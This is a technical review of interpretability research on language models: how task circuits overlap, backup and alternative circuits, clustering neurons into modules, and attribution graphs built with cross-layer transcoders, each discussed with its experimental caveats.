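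A circuit's components may depend more on the method used to find them than on the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeats its experiments with relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes through the model's nonlinear steps. For the same task, the circuits from relevance patching and EAP-IG overlapped by only 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks. The relevance patching circuits still showed little specificity, with a gap of 5.4 points. Overlap therefore depends partly on the method, so comparing figures across studies is risky.

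Addition was the one task with clearly specific components. When the researchers removed only the components in addition's circuit that were not also in another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Circuits made of neurons reversed the general pattern. They were much more specific, with a gap of 29.4 points, but a task's circuit covered only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered on a single example.

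### Running one task with another task's circuit

Overlap counts every edge equally, although a few edges may account for most of the model's behaviour on a task. Hanna and colleagues therefore also measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how much of the model's performance on task A remains when only task B's circuit is left intact. The median was 0.11 between two formal tasks and 0.14 between two functional ones. Between a formal and a functional task, it was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own group, and the separation was clearer for circuits made of whole components or neurons. This is some evidence of a division between formal and functional abilities, but even circuits for related tasks usually recovered only about a tenth of each other's behaviour.

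*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, from October 2026, controls more carefully for the form of the prompt. Its ten tasks include the same sums in digits and in words, and a task in which the model spells out an arithmetic expression without calculating it. Notation made little difference in Qwen3-8B, where the circuit for sums in words had a faithfulness of 0.61 on sums in digits, compared with 0.60 for the circuit found on digits. The researchers conclude that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits.

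The raw scores for Qwen3-8B, with circuits made of the top 2.5% of edges, are less tidy:

| Circuit found on | Sums in digits | Subject–verb agreement | Pronoun gender | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

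The arithmetic circuit is nearly useless for language, as the conclusion predicts. But the three language circuits recover 0.23 to 0.29 on arithmetic, about 40% to 50% of what arithmetic's own circuit recovers. The circuit for naming a category (a rose is a flower) does better on arithmetic than on either grammar task. These results support a separation in only one direction, and they don't show that the language tasks share a set of components.

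The strongest evidence against shared components came from two parsing tasks. In one, the model identifies which part of an arithmetic expression to calculate first, and in the other, the head word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. Both depend on how smaller units combine into larger ones. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit. The expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. The researchers suggest that the model may use a collection of rough heuristics instead of parsing an expression before calculating it, as a person would.

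Circuit size also affects these results. At the fixed size, the circuit for spelling out expressions scored 0.48 on sums. Transfer from the spelling circuits fell when the researchers instead used the smallest circuit for each task that reached a faithfulness of 0.85 on that task. The larger, fixed-size circuits probably included edges that spelling did not need.

### Shared heads and shared computations

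A head's output is a vector, and two tasks can use different parts of it. Suppose a head writes two numbers to the residual stream, one indicating whether the subject is plural and the other indicating which box was mentioned last. Patching replaces both numbers, so the head will appear in the circuits for agreement and for tracking objects even though the tasks share no computation. Cross-task faithfulness has the same weakness, because keeping the agreement circuit intact keeps the whole head, including the number that only object tracking uses. A researcher would have to split the head into finer parts to separate the two uses.

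Some shared heads do seem to serve a general function. In Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* identifies 14 MLP layers and three heads that belong to the circuits for all six tasks. One head sends 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which probably means that it does little most of the time. Another sends 74% to the body of the prompt and picks out the relevant parts: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in a task about people. This looks like one operation that many tasks use, but the evidence only describes where the head attends. The researchers did not analyse what the 14 MLP layers do.

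Earlier studies often took shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. For example, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, recalling an object's colour and indirect object identification (IOI), had 78% of their attention heads in common. In IOI, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The two tasks plausibly share a step, since both require finding an earlier word and copying it. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, which are unlikely to share an algorithm.

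Reuse is easier to recognise when the tasks have known steps in common. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) trained a transformer with 58 million parameters to perform ten operations on strings of symbols. One operation copies a string, another copies it and repeats the last symbol, and others reverse a string or join two strings. For each operation, they learned a mask like those of Csordás and colleagues, but the mask covered the individual entries of every attention and MLP layer's output instead of the weights. They replaced each entry outside the mask with its average value over examples of that operation. To check the method, they ran it on small transformers whose circuits they had built themselves, and it recovered every neuron.

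Each of the circuits for the six operations on a single string had a faithfulness above 0.94 on its own operation, where 1 means that its output distribution matches the full model's. Several of them, including the circuit for repeating a string, also copied strings well. Circuits for similar operations overlapped notably, although similar outputs may explain some of their success on each other's operations. Copying a string and copying it with the last symbol repeated give the same output until the end, so the researchers also scored the circuits on only the positions where the correct outputs differ.

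Mondorf and colleagues then combined circuits with set operations, such as the union of two circuits, which contains every entry that is in either. They report that such combinations can account for the model's behaviour on tasks that the original circuits did not cover. One would hope for this kind of result from a modular network, because a person could then understand some new behaviours by combining circuits they already know.

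But the model was a favourable case, because it was trained only on these operations and their combinations and, unlike most current language models, had separate halves for reading the input and writing the output. The averages may also have made the circuits look simpler than they are, because the mask can leave out an entry that only identifies the operation, since such an entry barely varies between examples.

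### Whether a task is one mechanism

Comparing tasks makes most sense if each task has one mechanism. Rai and colleagues show that the usual method would return a single circuit even if a task had two mechanisms. They mixed addition problems with a task in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads which object is in which box and then completes a phrase such as "Box D contains the". The addition circuit scored −0.17 on the box task and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the two tasks seem to use different mechanisms. Yet a single circuit found on an equal mix of both tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, compared with 0.92 and 0.60 for the separate circuits.

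The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset therefore does not show that the model treats every example in it the same way.

A single task can contain a similar mixture. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter. They tested 136 pairs of variants in three models to see whether the circuit for one variant worked on the other. It worked in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that variant, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

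The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. The 86 pairs that failed in only one direction are ambiguous, because one variant may need everything the other needs plus something more. Edge overlap poorly predicted whether a circuit would transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways and 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples before looking for circuits. Their method groups examples by which edges have the largest estimated effects on them, then finds one circuit per group. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 Small, it produced seven groups, each with examples of only one task. It also separated the variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. For the other pairs, its circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups. The method can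 indicate where a task should be divided, but it depends on the same effect estimates as ordinary circuit discovery.

### Backup parts and alternative circuits

Ablation can miss a part that the model uses, because other parts may compensate. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this. Wang and colleagues ablated heads in GPT-2 Small that supply the right name in the IOI task, and backup heads that had been largely inactive took over. McGrath and colleagues later found similar compensation after removing an important head or layer, and called it the hydra effect.

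Suppose the main head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and a backup head adds 2 only when the main head is missing. Ablating the main head lowers the difference by 1, a third of what the head normally contributes. Ablating only the backup has no effect. Compensation can also distort comparisons between tasks. If two tasks use the same head but only one has a backup for it, ablating the head will harm only the task without a backup, and the head will look specific to that task.

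Chen and colleagues found two equally good circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 that share few edges. They found the first by learning a mask over the model's edges, with every edge outside the mask set to zero. They found the second by repeating the search with a penalty for choosing edges from the first. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one on every example. They had only 96 edges in common, an overlap of 0.041. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46.

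The researchers found 20 such circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking as they added more circuits. One circuit had only three edges, and they could still find good circuits after excluding any one of the three. They also gave a proof that, under mild assumptions about superposition, many circuits with little overlap should exist for the same task. The intuition is that a large model has so many possible subgraphs that it is unlikely only one sparse subgraph works.

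It is less clear that the model uses all these circuits. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and kept every other edge, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between the two names. But the remaining edges included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. If the second circuit were a working backup, the model should still have been able to do the task. Either the 96 shared edges matter far more than the others, or the second circuit works only when most of the model is switched off. In the latter case, the search assembled a circuit that can do the task but that the intact model may not use.

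A low overlap between the circuits for two tasks is weak evidence that the tasks use different mechanisms. Chen and colleagues searched twice on one task and found circuits with an overlap of 0.041, lower than the median of 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found between different tasks. The two figures come from different models and methods, and Chen and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits that differ. But with only one circuit per task, nobody can tell whether another search would have found more in common.

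## Grouping a trained model's parts into modules

Comparing the circuits for different tasks can only reveal divisions between tasks that someone thought to compare. Other methods start from the whole model and sort its parts into groups without using a list of tasks. Researchers then study what each group does.

### Why a partition needs a control

The researcher first chooses the parts, such as neurons or attention heads, and a measure of how strongly each pair is related. The measure can be based on the weights between two parts, how closely their activations vary together, or how often both matter to the same prediction. An algorithm then divides the parts into groups, often by searching for the division with the highest modularity score Q. Finally, the researcher ablates the groups and compares the results with those for random groups or shuffled networks.

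The comparison is essential because, as Newman and Girvan warned, such algorithms can find groups even in a random network. *Slow structures, fast degrees of freedom, and the morphology of chess openings* (2026) found eight groups in a network of pawn structures, with a Q of 0.569. It then rewired the network at random 1,000 times, keeping each node's number of connections, and ran the same algorithm on every result. The random networks had 8.4 groups on average, so the number of groups was not evidence of real structure. The evidence was the original network's higher Q, since the random networks averaged only 0.444.

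Some algorithms are less likely to find groups that don't exist. *Local network growth* (2026) recommends the stochastic block model, which fits a statistical model of groups to the network and keeps only groups that improve the fit enough. This method found no groups in random networks.

A control also has to match the explanation it is meant to rule out. Attention heads might form groups only because heads in the same layer resemble each other, so *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) includes a control that shuffles heads only within their layers. Its other controls rewire the connections and scramble the timing of each head's activity.

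### The normalised cut

An early test of this kind on neural networks came from Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*. They treated each neuron as a node and the absolute value of each weight as the strength of a connection. They scored a division into k groups by its normalised cut, or n-cut:

n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) / vol(Xᵢ)

Here W(Xᵢ, X̄ᵢ) is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the connection strengths of every neuron in the group, so connections inside the group count twice. In the toy network of eight units, each half has four internal connections of 0.45 and two outgoing ones of 0.2. Its volume is 3.6 + 0.4 = 4, and the n-cut is 0.4/4 + 0.4/4 = 0.2. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leaves the group, here 10%,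 so a lower n-cut means better separation.

Finding the best division exactly would take too long, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method computes k eigenvectors of a matrix built from the connection strengths, which gives each neuron k coordinates. Strongly connected neurons tend to get similar coordinates, and the k-means algorithm then groups neurons that are close together. Most of the experiments used 12 groups. A random division into 12 equal groups would have an n-cut of about 11, since eleven twelfths of the connection strength would run between groups.

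### Trained networks against shuffled ones

Filan and colleagues studied image classifiers, not language models. For each trained network, they made 50 copies and randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix. They trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, or with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero. They also pruned some networks by gradually removing 90% of the weights.

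The table gives averages over five networks. The first four rows are for networks trained on handwritten digits. A CNN is a network that applies the same small filters across an image. VGG is a larger CNN, trained here on small colour photographs.

| Network (all pruned) | Trained n-cut | Shuffled n-cut | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
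| MLP with L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small CNN | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

In the MLPs with dropout, an average of 70% of a group's connection strength left the group, compared with 77% in their shuffled copies. This difference is about 23 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it, but it is small enough that the networks have only weak structural modularity.

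In some rows the shuffled copies look far more modular than the trained networks, probably because these networks have a few very large weights. Shuffling can leave two neurons joined by one large weight and only weakly connected to anything else, which makes them a nearly perfect group of two. A low n-cut alone is poor evidence of modularity. The comparison also depends on the number of groups. With two groups, none of 40 pruned MLPs looked more modular than its shuffled copies, but with four, seven or ten groups, nearly all did.

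Filan and colleagues also tried to find out what produces the clusters. They trained networks to add two digits shown side by side, so that a separate part of the network could read each digit. These networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the two values were closer, at 8.92 and 9.04.

Training on a mixture of two kinds of input did not have this effect. Networks trained on both digits and pictures of lines to count had an n-cut of 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines alone and the 8.88 for digits alone. If different regions had handled different inputs, the score should have been lower than both. So there is some evidence that these networks separated parallel computations on one input, but not that they separated the tasks for different inputs. The second kind of separation would give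 a language model a circuit for each task.

Clusters also appeared in networks that memorised random labels for 3,000 images of noise. All ten networks trained this way without dropout were more clustered than their shuffled copies, by about as much as networks trained on real digits. The clusters didn't appear in networks trained on 60,000 such images, which were too many to memorise. So clustering seems to come with learning, but memorising random labels has no obvious subtasks for the clusters to perform.

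### Removing the clusters

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such clusters matter to what a network does. They clustered neurons by weights or by correlated activations, either across the whole network or layer by layer. They then divided each cluster by layer, removed each piece, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from removing each of 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

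An unusually large share of the clusters did more damage when removed than most of their random counterparts, but the typical cluster was clearly more damaging than a random group in only 5 of 20 combinations of network and clustering method. In the VGG trained on small photographs, one method's typical cluster did only about half as much damage as a random group. Filan (2024) writes in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* that removing clusters harms accuracy more than removing random groups, which seems too strong a summary for most of these networks.

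The clusters also did not specialise in particular kinds of image. In all 20 combinations, the damage from removing a typical cluster varied less between image classes than that from removing a random group of neurons. However, a single artificial image could often activate the neurons in a cluster together more strongly than those in a random group. The neurons in a cluster may detect related visual features that many classes need.

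### Function modules in Qwen

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, group neurons by activation instead of by weights. They divide the neurons and a set of texts at the same time, so that each module consists of some neurons and the texts on which those neurons are most active. Their objective is the product of two scores, ξ × B:

ξ = Σₖ Σ_(u∈Uₖ, s∈Sₖ) A_us / Σₖ |Uₖ||Sₖ|

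B = K / Σₖ (1 / |Uₖ||Sₖ|)

Uₖ and Sₖ are the neurons and texts in module k, K is the number of modules, and A_us is neuron u's average activation on text s, relative to what is normal for that neuron. The first score, ξ, is the average activation inside modules. The second, B, is higher when modules are similar in size. With four neurons and four texts, two modules of two neurons and two texts each give B = 4, while a module with three of each and a module with one of each give B = 1.8. The uneven division would need more than twice the average activation to be chosen over the even one, even if the model had one large function and one small one.

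The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises the objective most, then does the same for each text, and repeats until nothing moves. Yu and colleagues ran it on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 5 to 20 modules. On the largest model with ten modules, it scored 25.2 million on the objective, compared with 16.9 million for the best of five standard clustering algorithms. The higher score is unsurprising, because the other algorithms aren't designed to maximise that objective.

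In a second, more informative test, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category, such as mathematics or translation, from the average activation of each module. With ten modules in the largest model, the classifier was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the best alternative clustering. With 15 modules, the figures were 82.4% and 79.1%. The modules clearly carry information about the category, but the alternative clusters carry nearly as much, and the comparison does not include random groups of neurons.

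Yu and colleagues named the modules by having a language model summarise the texts that activated each one most. The names include algorithmic programming, mathematics and writing. When they used 20 modules instead of ten, writing split into creative, formal and professional writing. They take this as evidence of a hierarchy of functions inside the model, but a clustering algorithm that has to produce more groups will usually divide topics more finely, whether or not the model has such a hierarchy.

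They also present a heat map in which each group of neurons is most active on its own group of texts. The algorithm would produce a fainter version of this pattern from noise, because it assigns each neuron to the group of texts where its average activation is highest. Suppose every activation were random, with a standard deviation of 1, and each of ten groups had 700 texts. A neuron's average over one group would have a standard deviation of about 1/√700, or 0.038. The highest of its ten averages would typically be about 1.54 times that, or 0.06, compared with 0 for a group picked at random. The actual figure for ten modules in the largest model was 0.70, so noise isn't a plausible explanation for most of it, and neurons do respond to topics.

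Activity alone doesn't show that the model uses these neurons as modules, because a neuron can be active on every mathematical text without helping to solve the problem. The main experiments include no ablations, so they don't show that removing the mathematics module would harm mathematics and leave translation intact. The method also puts every neuron in exactly one module, including neurons the model needs for almost any text.

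There is some reason not to assume that such groups act as units. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, grouped parts of Llama 2 models by the skills for which they mattered. The groups had distinct mixtures of skills, but these didn't match psychologists' categories such as memory and language. Training only the group associated with a dataset's skills gave no clear advantage in accuracy over training a random set of parts of the same size. Training all the parts worked best. One would expect training a skill's module to improve that skill more than training most other parts would, although this experiment was not an ablation.

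### A vocabulary of modular circuits

He, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global-level Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from circuits instead of single neurons. They want a vocabulary of small circuits, each with a description, that researchers could reuse when explaining a new task. Their method, ModCirc, first uses gradient estimates to find a circuit for each of several training tasks. It keeps the pieces that appear in at least two circuits and trains a second neural network to divide them into smaller ones. A language model then describes each piece based on the words that activate it most.

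He and colleagues list five properties of a good vocabulary. Reusability is the share of tasks whose circuits contain a given piece. Consistency is the largest share of tasks on which a piece has the same description. Locality means that a piece's parts are close together and behave similarly. Composability measures how much information one piece's output shares with the next piece's. Globality keeps the vocabulary small.

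ModCirc was tested on MedLLaMA, a medical model with 8 billion parameters, using four training tasks and four new ones. The modules it found had a reusability of 0.32 to 0.37 on the new tasks, compared with 0.17 to 0.21 for groups picked at random from the same shared parts and about 0.10 for groups picked at random from the original circuits. ModCirc therefore finds connected sets of parts that recur across tasks.

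But reuse matters only if a piece does the same job each time. The consistency score comes closest to measuring this, and ModCirc scored 0.26 to 0.40, against 0.26 to 0.37 for random groups from the circuits. On composability, it did no better than those random groups on any of the four tasks. The descriptions of the pieces are also vague. One of the first two is described as classifying medical conditions from symptoms and clinical information, and the other as classifying and diagnosing medical conditions from symptoms and clinical contexts. Such descriptions could fit almost any part of a medical model working on medical tasks.

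He and colleagues also built a vocabulary for GPT-2 Small from four other language tasks. It contained 23 of the 25 components that earlier researchers had identified for the IOI task, and 7 of the 8 for completing acronyms. These figures are hard to judge without a random comparison, because ModCirc keeps ten parts from each layer and a layer of GPT-2 Small has only 12 attention heads. If most of the parts it kept were heads, a random choice would have recovered about 21 of the 25 IOI components.

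The gradient estimates give some reason to think that the individual parts matter, but He et al. did not ablate the finished modules to see whether each has the effect its description predicts. They averaged their scores over five runs, which shows that the scores are stable but not that the runs found the same modules.

### Groups that pass an ablation test

Ablation can also filter out groups the model doesn't use. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. On each of ten million prompts, they estimated which five neurons in each layer most affected the model's prediction. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected from their separate frequencies, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups at six levels of detail.

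The researchers then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed on a prompt if removing it changed the prediction by a KL divergence of at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing the other neurons in the same MLP layers changed the prediction by at most 0.2. Removing nearly all of those layers' neurons also had to change the prediction, because otherwise the second result would not show that the group mattered. In every test, the researchers left in place a few neurons that matter on a large share of all prompts.

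One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. On prompts ending in "an", removing those six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four of the widely used neurons, out of the 86,016 in the same six layers, gave a median of 0.053. At least one group passed for at least one layer on 10.3% of all the new prompts, and for at least 12 layers on 3.3%.

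Shilov and colleagues also shuffled neurons between groups, keeping each group's size and layers and each neuron's frequency. In a smaller experiment, the real groups covered 9.9% of prompts and the shuffled groups 2.9%. The grouping therefore matters, but the shuffled groups still achieved nearly a third of the real groups' coverage. Perhaps many groups depend mainly on one or two strong neurons, which work regardless of the other neurons in the group. In the "an" group, one neuron alone restores most of the behaviour.

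The groups also depend on the texts and the level of detail, and the best single level covered only 5.7% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues, Yu and colleagues, and He and colleagues all studied models that other people had trained, so they couldn't check whether the same groups would form from different random starting weights. The neurons would differ, but if a module reflects how language models generally solve a problem, another training run should produce a group with the same function. Filan and colleagues trained several networks under each condition, but they compared the networks' n-cuts, not the functions of matching clusters.

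## Tracing circuits through learned replacement features

Sorting a model's neurons into groups doesn't change the neurons, so one that responds to both Korean text and academic citations still responds to both in any group. Some researchers instead train a second network to re-express the model's activations in new units, called features, and trace circuits through those. If a circuit of features is tidy, the tidiness might come from the language model, the second network or both.

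### Autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In the standard form, which Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) set out in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec

Here x is the model's activation vector, s holds the features' activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖s‖₁, which is the squared error plus a penalty on the total activation. The penalty keeps most features at zero on any one token. Some SAEs keep only the k most active features instead of using the penalty.

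For the three concepts stored as a triangle in two dimensions, an SAE with one feature per concept would undo the superposition when only one concept is present, because its ReLU removes the interference. When two concepts are present, its reconstruction would be half the correct length.

An SAE describes what a layer represents but not how the model computes it. Between a feature before an MLP and a feature after it lie thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, dealt with this by training transcoders. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input and has to produce the MLP's output, so its loss is

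‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's output and z its feature activations. The transcoder then takes the MLP's place, and the direct influence of one feature on a later one has a simple form. It is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of the direction it writes and the direction the later feature reads. If the dot product is 0.3, an activation of 2 contributes 0.6 and an activation of 0.5 contributes 0.15. The activation depends on the prompt, but the 0.3 is the same on every prompt.

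SAEs do not provide such a constant, because a feature's effect on an MLP's output depends on the rest of the input. Patching on one prompt might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it.

Transcoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that transcoders with an added linear path from input to output offer a better trade-off than SAEs between interpretability and preserving performance.

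Separate transcoders for each layer often learn several copies of one feature, because a model may compute something once and then strengthen it over many layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstruction for layer ℓ is

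ŷ^ℓ = Σ_(ℓ′≤ℓ) W_dec^(ℓ′→ℓ) a^ℓ′

where a^ℓ′ holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ′. On a prompt about Copenhagen's country, per-layer transcoders gave a chain of seven steps made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT replaced the chain with features in the first layer. Researchers are still changing how CLTs learn: *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, lets the number of active features vary between layers.

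### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues build it in five steps.

The method first replaces every MLP with the reconstruction from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). The resulting replacement model is only a rough copy. For an 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out the easiest predictions by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

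Next, they run the original model on the chosen prompt and freeze its attention patterns, so each head moves information between the same positions in the same proportions. They also freeze the divisors the model uses to normalise the residual stream.

The third step adds an error term at each layer and position, equal to the difference between the MLP's actual output and the CLT's reconstruction. With these corrections, the replacement reproduces the original model's output exactly on that prompt. The error terms would produce this match for any features, so it is not evidence that the features are right.

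With everything else frozen, the influence of one feature on the input to another is linear, so the fourth step is to compute each edge as

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

Here a_s is the source feature's activation, and w_(s→t) sums the contributions of all direct routes from source to target, including those through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from a Texas feature, 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals and −0.2 from an error term, for a total input of 3.0. CLT features use JumpReLU, which outputs the input if it is above a threshold and zero otherwise. If the threshold is 2.5, the feature is active at 3.0. Without the Texas feature, its input would be 1.0 and it would be inactive, so removing an edge that supplies two thirds of the input can eliminate all of the activation.

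The last step prunes the graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. The researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. In the example, the Texas feature's share is 2.0/3.4, or 0.59. If the Austin feature in turn has a share of 0.5 in the output, the Texas feature's influence along that path is 0.29. Adding up all paths of every length gives

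B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A is now the matrix of rescaled edges. The researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. The default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

### From Dallas to Austin

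Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They labelled the features in the pruned graph by reading texts that activate them, then grouped by hand those with similar roles into "supernodes".

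The resulting diagram shows two routes to "Austin". Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which promote "Austin". Features for the word "capital" activate features for naming a capital, which also promote "Austin". This suggests that the model works out the state before it names the city, although the researchers also found signs of a shortcut alongside this two-step process.

They then tested the diagram on the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened the features for naming a capital and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

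This looks like functional modularity. One group of features supplies the state, another supplies the request for a capital, and the step that combines them also works for a different state. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar separation in a graph for the sum 36 + 59, with one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size. They could disrupt either path while leaving the other mostly intact. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should give 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91.

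The researchers intervened more forcefully than ablation does, by setting features to negative multiples of their original activations, which the features never reach on their own. They also often tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The reported cases are selected successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

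### Connections that hold on every prompt

A graph for one prompt can look sparse because few features are active. In the largest CLT for Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features were active at a typical token. The training penalty directly encourages this sparse use. Structural modularity would also require few connections among all 30 million features.

Those connections are easy to calculate. The virtual weight between two features is the dot product of what the first writes, summed over the layers in between, and what the second reads. But many virtual weights are interference. In the triangle, a feature that writes along the quoted-string direction and one that reads along the Korean-text direction have a virtual weight of −0.5, even if a link between them serves no purpose in the model. A graph for one prompt omits the connection unless both features are active.

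In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write that they studied single prompts mainly to avoid this problem. They trained two toy networks from different random starting points, each representing 100 concepts in 20 dimensions. The useful weights agreed across the two networks, while the interference weights were unrelated. In a more realistic toy network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not separate them.

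One remedy is to scale each virtual weight by how often and how strongly its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this ranked more sensible connections at the top, but also ranked some tiny weights highly. It also hid inhibition, because a feature that always suppresses another is never active alongside it. Restricting the analysis to features active on two-digit sums worked better, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

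Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the problem in a trained one-layer transformer. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. The largest virtual weight directly from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight could only make predictions worse.

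They then removed the weights with the least estimated effect on the output. Removing 70% raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Nearly half of a random sample of weights lowered the loss on average, so better filtering is unlikely to leave a sparse network. With these units, the model is not structurally modular in a way that would make it easy to read, though Turner and colleagues suspect that other units would give a sparser description.

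### Unexplained error and frozen attention

Error terms are the parts of the model's activations that the features don't account for. The largest CLT for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. One prompt, written in scrambled capitals, asked for malware, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had led to the refusal, even though an explanation would be valuable for unusual prompts like this one.

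A feature can also reproduce the correct activations through a mechanism the model doesn't use. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over many layers. If the model works this way, the CLT's shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism. The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because one early feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of active features. *Cross Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* argues that the training objective rewards unfaithful circuits, though one reader replied that the post's test task allowed a faithful one-layer solution.

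Interventions indicate that the graphs are more reliable for short steps than for long chains. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially with each further layer.

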